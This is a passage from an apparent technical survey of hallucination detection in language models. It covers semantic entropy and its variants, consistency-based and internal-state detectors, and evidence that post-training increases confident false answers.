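Omission is less of a problem with short answers, but differences in wording matter more. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary, and called this measure semantic entropy.

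The first step is to sample several answers to the same question. The second is to sort them into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. Entailment has to hold in both directions because a precise answer usually entails a vague one: "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not the reverse. The procedure takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. The third step is to compute the entropy over the groups:

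SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning c, which is the sum of the probabilities of all wordings with that meaning. In practice, one estimates it by adding up the probabilities of the sampled wordings for each meaning and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. If the model's token probabilities are hidden, one can instead use the share of samples with each meaning, which gives the discrete version of the measure.

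Take the invented drug tesprolane again, and ask a model ten times by how much it cut monthly migraine days. Six answers say 38% in various wordings, three say 25% and one says 44%. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give log 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples. If all ten answers say 38%, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers to an easy question, even though the drug does not exist. (Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which turn 0.90 nats into 1.30 bits.)

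Kuhn and colleagues show how much grouping answers by meaning can change the entropy. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 when these count as three answers and 0.33 when the first two are merged.

They tested the measure on OPT, an open model with up to 30 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a given passage. In ten samples per question, the largest model gave an average of 1.9 distinct answers to the trivia questions it got right and 3.9 to those it got wrong. For CoQA, the averages were 1.3 and 1.8. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct answers gave 0.79 and 0.66, so on trivia most of the benefit came from grouping the answers and little from the entropy formula.

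The grouping was correct for 92.7% of a hand-labelled sample from TriviaQA and 95.5% of one from CoQA. Longer or looser answers are harder to group. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a language model's entailment judgments matched a human rater's on about 80% of answer pairs.

### The *Nature* study

The best-known test of semantic entropy is *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google search queries and school arithmetic. The models answered in full sentences. Some of the datasets come with reference passages, but the models didn't see them because they made too few errors to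 study when they did. For each question, a model gave ten answers at temperature 1, which were used to calculate the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1, which GPT-4 marked as right or wrong. The paper then measured how well the entropy predicted GPT-4's marks.

Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. A method called P(True), which prompts the model to assess whether the main answer is true after showing it its own sampled answers, had 0.698. A classifier trained on the models' internal states and on answers already marked right or wrong had 0.687, and did worse when the training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no such training, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) improved with model size, so it may now match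 semantic entropy.

Some of the errors came from how the procedure grouped answers. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date, so the procedure put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. The procedure can also group different answers together. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford group behind the method, describes a case in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. According to the post, the method takes about ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

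Biographies needed a different procedure because a model that rewrites a paragraph may cover the person's family in one version and their career in another, and this variation isn't evidence about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage, and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three times, with the claim itself left out of the question. The researchers computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions. This required 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 21 short biographies.

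They also loosened the test for equal meaning to accept one-way entailment if neither answer contradicted the other. If more than half the answers contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown", the claim got the maximum score for that question. The method ranked the claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Farquhar and colleagues traced most of its mistakes to poorly targeted questions.

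Including the original claim among the answers matters. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a shorter procedure that generates 25 new responses, classifies each as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neither, and scores the claim by the entropy over these three classes. A claim that all 25 responses contradict therefore scores 0, the same as a claim that all 25 support. SelfCheckGPT avoids this problem because it measures agreement with the sentence being checked.

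### Arbitrary errors and systematic ones

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. The researchers exclude errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods that training has rewarded.

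GPT-4 marked wrong answers of every kind, not just confabulations, so Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also infer from the score that confabulations make up a large share of models' errors. That inference is reasonable for the models and questions they used, and it fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues about rarely seen facts. But the share could easily differ for newer models or for questions about popular misconceptions, and an average AUROC does not measure it.

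### Better grouping, fewer samples, rephrased questions

Later work mostly keeps the premise and tries to measure disagreement better or more cheaply.

Hard groups fail when answers get longer. Two long answers rarely entail each other exactly, so each ends up in its own group and the discrete entropy is log 10 for nearly every question. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between answer length and the number of groups. Their alternative, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, does without groups:

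SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp( f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ )

The function f measures how similar two of the n answers are, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. Higher scores mean more disagreement. For three answers, with τ = 1 and each answer's similarity to itself equal to 1, the score is −2.03 if every pair has a similarity of 0.9 and −1.60 if every pair has a similarity of 0.1. Discrete semantic entropy is 1.10 in both cases if none of the answers entail each other. Nguyen and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their score, in which answers in different groups count as having nothing in common. With two small open models, the new score beat semantic entropy on question answering, summarization and translation. It still needs about ten samples, and the user has to choose f and τ. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026)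 keeps the groups but lets an answer belong partly to several.

A small sample also misses some meanings. If a model spreads its probability evenly over twenty answers with different meanings, the true entropy is 3.0 nats, but the entropy observed in ten samples cannot exceed 2.3. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty measures, reports that both usual estimates of semantic entropy are too low, and that estimating the number of unseen meanings corrects this. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian estimation to make better use of each sample, and matches the performance of other estimators with 41% fewer generated answers on average.

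*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated sampling only during training. The method samples ten answers to each training question, labels the question as having high or low semantic entropy, and trains a linear classifier, or probe, to predict that label from the model's internal state. The trained probe needs only a single answer, and can even work from the state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Training does not require knowing the right answers, and the probes carried over to new datasets better than probes trained to predict correctness. However, they did not match full sampling. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which reuses the probes for answers based on retrieved documents, cites a loss of about 10% in precision. The probes also require access to the model's internal states. Because they are trained to predict disagreement,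 a question is labelled as low entropy even if the model gives the same false answer in all ten samples.

Rephrasing the question seems the change most likely to help with repeated falsehoods, because a false answer might depend on the exact wording. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, show that models from several families answer a factual question correctly and then fail on a paraphrase. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, tested whether paraphrases improve detection. They generated three paraphrases of each question and sampled eight answers to each paraphrase, giving 24 answers per question. They also improved the grouping of answers by merging those that are identical or have very similar embeddings before checking entailment, and then revising the borderline cases. The table shows the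 AUROC with each change alone and with both, on 500 questions per dataset. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Dataset and model | Semantic entropy | Rephrasing only | Better grouping only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passage, Llama3-8B | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD with passage, Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| SQuAD without passage, Llama3-8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.801 | 0.806 |
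| SQuAD without passage, Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |

Better grouping helped in every row. Rephrasing alone helped in three rows and hurt in three. Rephrasing added about 0.05 on top of better grouping for Qwen without passages, and almost nothing for Llama.

One reason for the weak effect may be that a language model wrote the paraphrases. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) studies a different task, recognising ambiguous questions, and finds that paraphrases by a language model lowered the measured uncertainty instead of raising it. The AUROC was 0.637 with these paraphrases and 0.708 with mechanical edits that ignored meaning. The paper's explanation is that a model must choose one reading of a question to paraphrase it, which removes the ambiguity before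 anyone measures it.

Other proposals alter the probabilities. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* trains the model to give more varied answers, so that hidden uncertainty is more likely to show. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) adjust each answer's probability according to how unstable that probability is, using mathematics from quantum physics. They report consistent gains across 116 experiments, all on models with at most 13 billion parameters.

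### Does consistency track correctness?

In February 2026, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi examined the premise itself in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. They kept the questions the same but varied the prompt around them in ways that should not affect the answers. They tested 16 open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled or swapped the worked examples in the prompt (50 versions), shuffled the answer options (20) or paraphrased the text (10).

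Prompt multiplicity occurs when different versions of a prompt give about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. It is measured by ambiguity, the share of questions for which at least two versions lead to different answers. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama2-13B-Chat had an accuracy of 34.8%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, but an ambiguity of 61%. Llama3-8B-Instruct had nearly the same accuracy, 34.6%, but an ambiguity of 31%. On a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B changed its answer with the order of the options, while Llama3-8B-Instruct always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

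Across all 16 models, ambiguity ranged from 31% to 70% on Med-HALT and from 14% to 23% on TruthfulQA. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a single deviating answer makes a question ambiguous and the number and type of versions differed between benchmarks. But TruthfulQA had the lowest ambiguity even though it had the most versions, and so the most chances for an answer to deviate. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable across versions. For example, when asked who first refused to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently answered Rosa Parks instead of the reference answer, Claudette Colvin.

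Ganesh and colleagues then asked what detectors respond to. They called a question consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt led to the same answer with a probability of at least 0.8. (If nine versions in ten give one answer and the tenth gives another, this probability is 0.82.) They tested four detection scores on three benchmarks. For each model they computed the average score of its correct answers and of its incorrect ones, which gave 16 pairs of averages, and used a Wilcoxon test to see whether the two differed systematically. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. The table gives the p-values, where a small value means that the averages reliably differ:

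| Benchmark | Compared by | Perplexity | Entropy over options | Surprisal | "SelfCheck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Correctness | 0.899 | 0.063 | 0.782 | 0.065 |
| TruthfulQA | Consistency | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.025 | <0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Correctness | 0.039 | <0.001 | 0.231 | 0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Consistency | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Med-HALT | Correctness | <0.001 | 0.404 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
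| Med-HALT | Consistency | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 |

At the 0.05 significance level, the scores differed with the consistency of the answers in 11 of the 12 cases and with their correctness in six. None of the four scores differed with correctness on TruthfulQA, where the errors are mostly stable. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors measure consistency rather than correctness.

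The experiment does not support this claim for all detectors. A p-value shows whether a difference in averages is reliable, but it does not measure how well a score separates individual answers, and the researchers say the scores may predict more than this test reveals. The 16 models come from only six families, so they are not independent. The p-values for correctness also change when the consistency threshold moves from 0.8 to 0.7, even though the test as described does not use that threshold, so the exact figures call for some caution. More importantly, the experiment did not include semantic entropy. Its "SelfCheck" score is the probability that the model answers yes when asked whether its statement is correct, with no resampling, and its entropy score is calculated over the multiple-choice options.

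Still, the conclusion should apply even more strongly to semantic entropy, because that score measures only consistency. It also agrees with what Cheang and colleagues found about internal states. The premise is partly right, because a model's answers usually vary when it is guessing, and an AUROC of 0.79 shows that this happens often enough to be useful. But a model can also give consistent answers without knowing the fact, wherever a popular mistake is the most likely continuation.

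The results also change what a false positive means. If a model answers one version of a prompt correctly and the next incorrectly, Ganesh and colleagues class both answers as randomness, since the correct one was partly luck. A consistency check that flags the correct answer is therefore mistaken about that answer, but it has still detected that the model doesn't answer the question reliably.

Supplying the model with retrieved documents made more answers consistently correct. It also turned some stable errors into unstable ones, because different paraphrases of a question retrieved different documents. Without retrieval, Llama3-8B-Instruct mostly answered that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. With retrieval, it gave the correct year, 1989, but only when the search found the right page, and its consistency on that question fell from 0.82 to 0.45. A consistency check would probably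 have missed the error without retrieval but could detect it with retrieval.

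## Confident fabrications: false claims that look normal to statistical detectors

Outlier scores and consistency checks both tend to miss an error if the model gives it a high probability and repeats it every time. Such confident fabrications arise in at least three ways.

Sometimes a model learns a false claim from its training text. Llama3-8B-Instruct's answer about Rosa Parks is probably an example, because many texts describe her as the first person to refuse to give up a seat.

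A model may also give the same invented answer repeatedly when it lacks the fact. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked LLaDA, a small open model, three times what sport Masahito Noto plays. It answered baseball every time, but he plays football. Probably few texts call him a baseball player, but a Japanese name in a question about sport may be enough to make "baseball" the most likely next word.

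Finally, a model may confidently give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly when asked in another form. Researchers can identify these cases by asking again more plainly. It is harder to tell whether a model learned a falsehood from its training text or invented the answer, because it behaves the same way in both cases and only a search of that text could show which happened.

How common each kind of error is depends on the questions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai et al., 2026) sorts errors by their apparent cause. On TriviaQA, 48% came from a firmly learned wrong association, 37% from missing knowledge, and 11% from wording that misled a model which knew the answer. On ScientistQA, whose questions give several clues about a scientist, 5% came from wrong associations, 43% from missing knowledge, and 35% from misleading wording. The sorting rules differed between benchmarks,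 so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

### Wrong answers from models that know the right ones

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, set absorbed falsehoods aside and asked whether a model can be certain of a wrong answer when it demonstrably knows the right one. They took questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, and selected cases in three steps:

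1. They asked each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling, and kept it only if the model consistently gave the right answer.
2. They put the question into a longer prompt that should not affect the answer, and kept it only if the model now answered wrongly.
3. They kept only the wrong answers whose certainty was above a threshold.

One of the longer prompts imitates a child who wants help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test, and has Bob answer the questions. With the second prompt, a model might give a wrong answer because a student like Bob would. That explanation doesn't apply to the child's prompt, but confident errors appeared with both.

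Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that minimized the total number of wrong answers classed as certain and right answers classed as uncertain. They set it using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Wrong answers are rare in the natural mix, so the best threshold there would have been lower, and more errors would have counted as certain.

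Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still lay above this stricter threshold, depending on the model and the measure. About a fifth of Mistral-7B's wrong answers with the child's prompt had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty was also at least as high for the wrong answers of Gemma-2-27B as for those of the smaller, 9-billion-parameter version.

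Any certainty threshold will class some errors as confident, so these cases could have been noise. To test this, the researchers compared the questions that produced confident errors under the two prompts, using the Jaccard similarity (the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either). For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the similarity was 27%, compared with 3.6% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. Across all models, datasets and measures, the real overlap was roughly two to nine times the random overlap, so the same questions tend to produce confident errors under both prompts. Part of the overlap may come from questions that draw confident answers whether right or wrong, but that would still be a stable pattern rather than noise.

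The design relies on the claim that a model which answers correctly in one setting still holds the fact when it errs in another. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested this by steering, or altering a model's internal state as it runs to push it towards correct answers. Steering can only bring out a fact that the model has stored. It removed up to 22% of the errors on questions that the model could answer correctly when asked plainly, but less than 8% of the errors on questions that it consistently got wrong. This result supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering left most errors of both kinds in place. In this follow-up, models were certain of their wrong answers in 9% to 43% of the errors they made despite having the knowledge.

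### Near-certain errors after post-training

The difference between the two versions of Mistral suggests that post-training makes the problem worse. Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 9,758 questions from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, which covers people, places and works, many of them obscure.

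They counted an answer as near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95 (a perplexity of at most about 1.05). The table shows the number and share of near-certain answers that were wrong.

| Model | Near-certain errors, base | Near-certain errors, post-trained | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
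| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

After post-training, the number of near-certain errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong also rose, so a user who trusts only such answers is much worse off with the post-trained model. The higher count alone could have been harmless, because post-training also made the models more confident when they were right, and a higher threshold might have restored the old balance. Two annotators checked 500 of the near-certain errors and confirmed 493 as real falsehoods, such as the claim that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*.

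The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. For Qwen3-8B, near-certain errors rose from 50 to 1,768 in one comparison and from 92 to 924 in another. But they rose in every comparison, and the chat format explains only part of the increase. When Huang and colleagues asked three post-trained models questions without the chat format, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as their base versions.

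In one series of models, whose developers published every intermediate version, near-certain errors increased at each stage of post-training. The base model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, made 63 in this test. The count rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after preference optimization (which trains the model to favor the better of two answers), and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked results.

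For preference optimization, the paper offers a mathematical explanation. In the common method known as direct preference optimization, the loss for a pair of answers is

L = −log σ(βΔ)

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and Δ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). It gets smaller as Δ grows but never reaches zero, so training always pushes the two answers further apart. If the model doesn't know which answer is true, this makes it more confident without making it better informed.

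A cap on βΔ reduced near-certain errors by 35% after eight passes over the preference data, but by only 2% after a single pass. The unlimited push therefore seems to matter mainly when training runs for many passes. It also can't explain the increases at the other two stages, where the loss is different.

### What happens to semantic entropy

Huang and colleagues then sampled ten new answers to questions that the models had answered wrongly with near certainty. At temperature 0.7, Mistral's post-trained model repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 72%. At temperature 1, the setting Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy, the figures fell to 44% and 50%, but the right answer appeared in only 11% to 12% of cases.

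The paper also reports that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and only 0.51 for post-trained ones. It does not specify which answers these figures cover, so the 0.51 does not establish that semantic entropy fails on all modern assistants. In the closest detailed result, a test of only near-certain answers (500 right and 500 wrong for each model), agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The 0.51 therefore very likely describes near-certain answers too.

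By the counts in the table, these near-certain errors made up 5% to 16% of all wrong answers from the post-trained models. Semantic entropy still works to some extent when errors of every kind are included. Tong, Bai and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 on TriviaQA for the post-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B. The base models made so few near-certain errors that it is unclear whether the 0.78 describes comparable answers.

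The near-certain errors seem to be of more than one kind. For each one, Huang and colleagues checked where the model had ranked the first token of the right answer. On TriviaQA the median rank was 5 or 6, so the right answer was often close behind. On PopQA it was 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the models mostly lacked the fact and made up an answer. Near-certain errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. This qualifies the finding by Cheang and colleagues that detectors do well on errors about obscure people. That may be true of most such errors, but post-training can add confident ones.

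### Repeated errors and varying errors

A consistency check will do badly on errors that were selected because the model repeats them. Darshan and colleagues tried to find out how much of the difficulty remains without this circular selection. They asked four post-trained models questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, the last of which requires combining two facts. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, write one token at a time. The other two, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which start with a masked answer and fill in the words over many steps.

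Each model answered each question three times, and a question counted as an error if none of the three responses contained the correct answer. The researchers called the error repeated if at least two responses agreed and varying if all three differed. They scored every question by how many pairs of responses disagreed. The AUROC of this score was between 0.34 and 0.55 for repeated errors, which is near or below chance, and between 0.80 and 0.96 for varying errors.

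Much of this gap follows from the definitions. With three answers, the disagreement score is usually 0 if all agree, 2/3 if two agree and 1 if none do. Varying errors have the highest scores by construction, so any detector based on that score will rank them as suspect. The AUROC then mostly reflects how often the answers to the other questions vary. Those questions include some that the model got right only once in three attempts, which helps to explain how the AUROC for repeated errors can fall below 0.5. Darshan and colleagues recognize the circularity and treat the raw gap only as a description.

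They then kept the same division into repeated and varying errors but tried two other scores. One compares the words in the full responses, and the other compares their meaning by using an embedding model to turn each text into a vector. Varying errors were still easier to detect than repeated ones in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The difference in AUROC was 0.13 to 0.29 for the word score and 0.08 to 0.26 for the meaning score.

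The new scores use the same three responses that were used to classify the errors, so some circularity remains. For LLaDA, the researchers therefore generated 18 answers to each of 50 questions per dataset, used nine to classify the errors and scored the other nine. The gap was about 0.3 for both scores on TriviaQA, 0.14 for words and 0.08 for meaning on HotpotQA, and 0.07 for words and 0.02 for meaning on PopQA. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect, but how much harder depends on the questions, and the test with separate answers covers one model and few questions.

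The number of repeated errors also depends on the test for whether two answers agree. The main analysis compares their words. A stricter version requires each answer to entail the other, as semantic entropy does. The table gives the range over the three datasets.

| Model | Repeated errors, by shared words | Repeated errors, by mutual entailment |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
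| Llama-3.1-8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |
| Dream | 16–30% | 7–20% |

Under both criteria, Dream repeats itself least. When both models were asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA said *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. Of the 347 questions that both models got wrong, there were 181 on which LLaDA repeated its error and Dream's errors varied, and only 17 on which the reverse happened. How hard a question is for a consistency check therefore depends on the model.

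Some repeated errors are refusals rather than fabrications. In one of the paper's examples, Llama answered three times that it could not determine the religion of St George's Cathedral because there are several cathedrals with that name. For LLaDA and Dream, repeated refusals dominated in at most 2.2% of the errors compared.

### Signals inside the model

Two answers can look equally confident even if the model produced them differently. In the diffusion models, researchers can observe this process directly by recording when each word of the answer became fixed and how confident the model was beforehand. Darshan and colleagues trained a detector on such records from single answers. Its AUROC for repeated errors was 0.60 to 0.79, so the records do help identify these errors. Most chatbots are not diffusion models, so researchers have tried other signals for them.

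**Final-layer entropy.** Huang and colleagues used token entropy, which also reflects how the last few percent of probability are spread, to separate near-certain errors from near-certain correct answers. The AUROC was 0.69 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B, clearly better than agreement among samples but hardly better than the answer's own probability (0.66 and 0.72). Even among near-certain answers, a mean probability of 0.999 is evidently a somewhat better sign of correctness than 0.96.

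An AUROC of this size gives little practical benefit. Withholding the 20% of near-certain answers with the highest entropy raised the accuracy of the rest from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. Entropy can be computed for any topic without training, but the paper does not test whether a threshold set on one topic works on another.

Besides measuring semantic entropy, a detector can use a probe trained to predict from the model's internal vectors, or activations, whether an answer is correct. On 4,000 near-certain answers, half of them wrong, Huang and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82 with probes on the middle and late layers of versions of Mistral-7B. This result is in tension with their claim that false answers show no early warning inside the model. They based that claim on converting each layer's state into token probabilities, which can miss information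 that a trained probe finds.

These probes were trained and tested on questions from the same collections, so the result gives little evidence of how well they would work on new topics. It may help somewhat to train probes specifically on confident errors that a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge. In *HACK*, probes trained this way did 1% to 5% better than general-purpose methods.

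Tong, Bai and colleagues tested transfer by training three existing internal-signal detectors on questions about scientists, then applying them unchanged to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The AUROCs were 0.56, 0.61 and 0.75. Artem Shelmanov, in MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), attributes poor transfer to the activations that most such detectors use as input. He argues that a detector trained on them memorizes which topics the model handles well instead of learning a general notion of confidence.

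Shelmanov's group therefore trained small add-on networks on the model's output scores and its attention maps, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. These networks did better than other trained detectors on every new topic except landmarks, and those trained on English also worked on German, Chinese and Russian. However, the group tested them on errors in general, so the results don't show whether they would find confident errors.

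**Gradient sensitivity.** In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) start from the conjecture that if many different texts support a fact, small changes to the model's weights should hardly affect it, while a memorized error should depend on more precise weight values. In optimization terms, the fact would lie in a flat minimum of the loss and the error in a sharp one.

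Measuring sharpness directly would take too much computation, so they use an approximation. They first pick out the name in the model's answer and compute the gradient g, which describes how the weights of the last layer block would have to change to make that name more probable. They then add random noise to the numerical representation of the question and compute the gradient again, as g′. The score is

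S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

If g has length 2 and the noise turns it by 60 degrees, the score is 1. If g has length 0.2 and turns by 10 degrees, the score is about 0.003.

To test the score on confident errors, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question and kept only the questions with consistent answers. Across two Llama models and three datasets, the score's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The advantage ranged from 0.19 on SQuAD to 0.01 on TriviaQA. Some of this advantage may come from ordinary uncertainty that the selection did not remove, because g tends to be longer when the name has a lower probability.

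The score needs no training, so it can't memorize topics. But it requires the model's weights, which rules it out for users of commercial models, and it takes more computation than generating an answer. Rare facts may also lie in sharp minima, since a model has to memorize them from few texts. Liew and colleagues regard the resulting false positives as acceptable caution where mistakes have serious consequences. For someone checking specialist claims, though, these false positives are a drawback, like those perplexity produces for rare surnames.

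**Removing misleading keywords.** *When the Wrong Key Wins* starts with a question asking which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton had played with the All-Stars, but the model picked Clapton. The proposed explanation is that the model associated "Warner Bros. Records" with Clapton so strongly that the clue ruling him out had too little effect.

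Tong, Bai and colleagues describe this as competition between two associations, or keys. Under some simplifying assumptions, the odds of the right answer against the wrong one are proportional to

(π_r / π_w) × ( P(question | r) / P(question | w) )

where r and w are the keys that lead to the right and the wrong answer, and π is how common each was in training. If the wrong association was four times as common and the question's wording favors the right one by three to one, the wrong answer still wins by four to three. The researchers tested the role of frequency by training three small models further on texts about fictional people. As they increased how often a fact appeared with one person, all three models came to prefer that person when a question mentioned the fact.

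The detector looks for such competition by comparing the probability of the model's answer with that of a rival answer while neutralizing each keyword in the question in turn. It then removes the keyword that affects the comparison most and repeats the procedure with the rest. If the original answer was wrong, removing the misleading keyword often makes the right answer more probable, whereas if it was right, removing the decisive keyword usually leaves neither answer clearly favored. A classifier learns to distinguish these two patterns.

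On ScientistQA questions for which Llama-3.1-8B demonstrably had the facts, the detector's AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.52 for semantic entropy. On all ScientistQA questions, including those where the model lacked the facts, it was 0.79. After training only on scientists, the detector reached 0.93 on athletes, musicians and buildings, far above the older detectors. These new questions also consisted of clues and two candidates, so the result shows transfer to new topics but not to new kinds of questions. For open questions, another language model has to supply the rival answer. On school mathematics, the detector's AUROC was 0.75, below SelfCheckGPT's 0.79.

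The method also depends on the model having learned the right answer. If it has learned a falsehood instead, removing a keyword can't bring out the truth. In the same experiments, a checker that compared both candidates with the scientists' full profiles had an AUROC of 0.99 on all ScientistQA questions.

### Frontier models that answer when they could abstain

The models in these experiments are open and small, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters and at most 27 billion. Large commercial models also repeat errors. When Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro abstain whenever two answers disagreed, about a third of its wrong answers remained. Comparing three or four answers would probably have exposed some of them.

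Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark tests how often language models give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. It has 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering, and its main score penalizes wrong answers. When the company introduced it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning that they gave right answers only marginally more often than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

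The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − right answers)

If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 40, its rate is 10/50, or 20%. If another model answers 90 correctly and 8 wrongly, and abstains on 2, its rate is 8/10, or 80%, even though it made fewer errors. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't give the right answer, so a reader also needs the model's accuracy to know how many of its answers are false.

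Models differ widely on this measure. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, quotes the company's rates as 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. The differences don't follow size or general ability in any simple way, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that guessing depends heavily on what developers reward.

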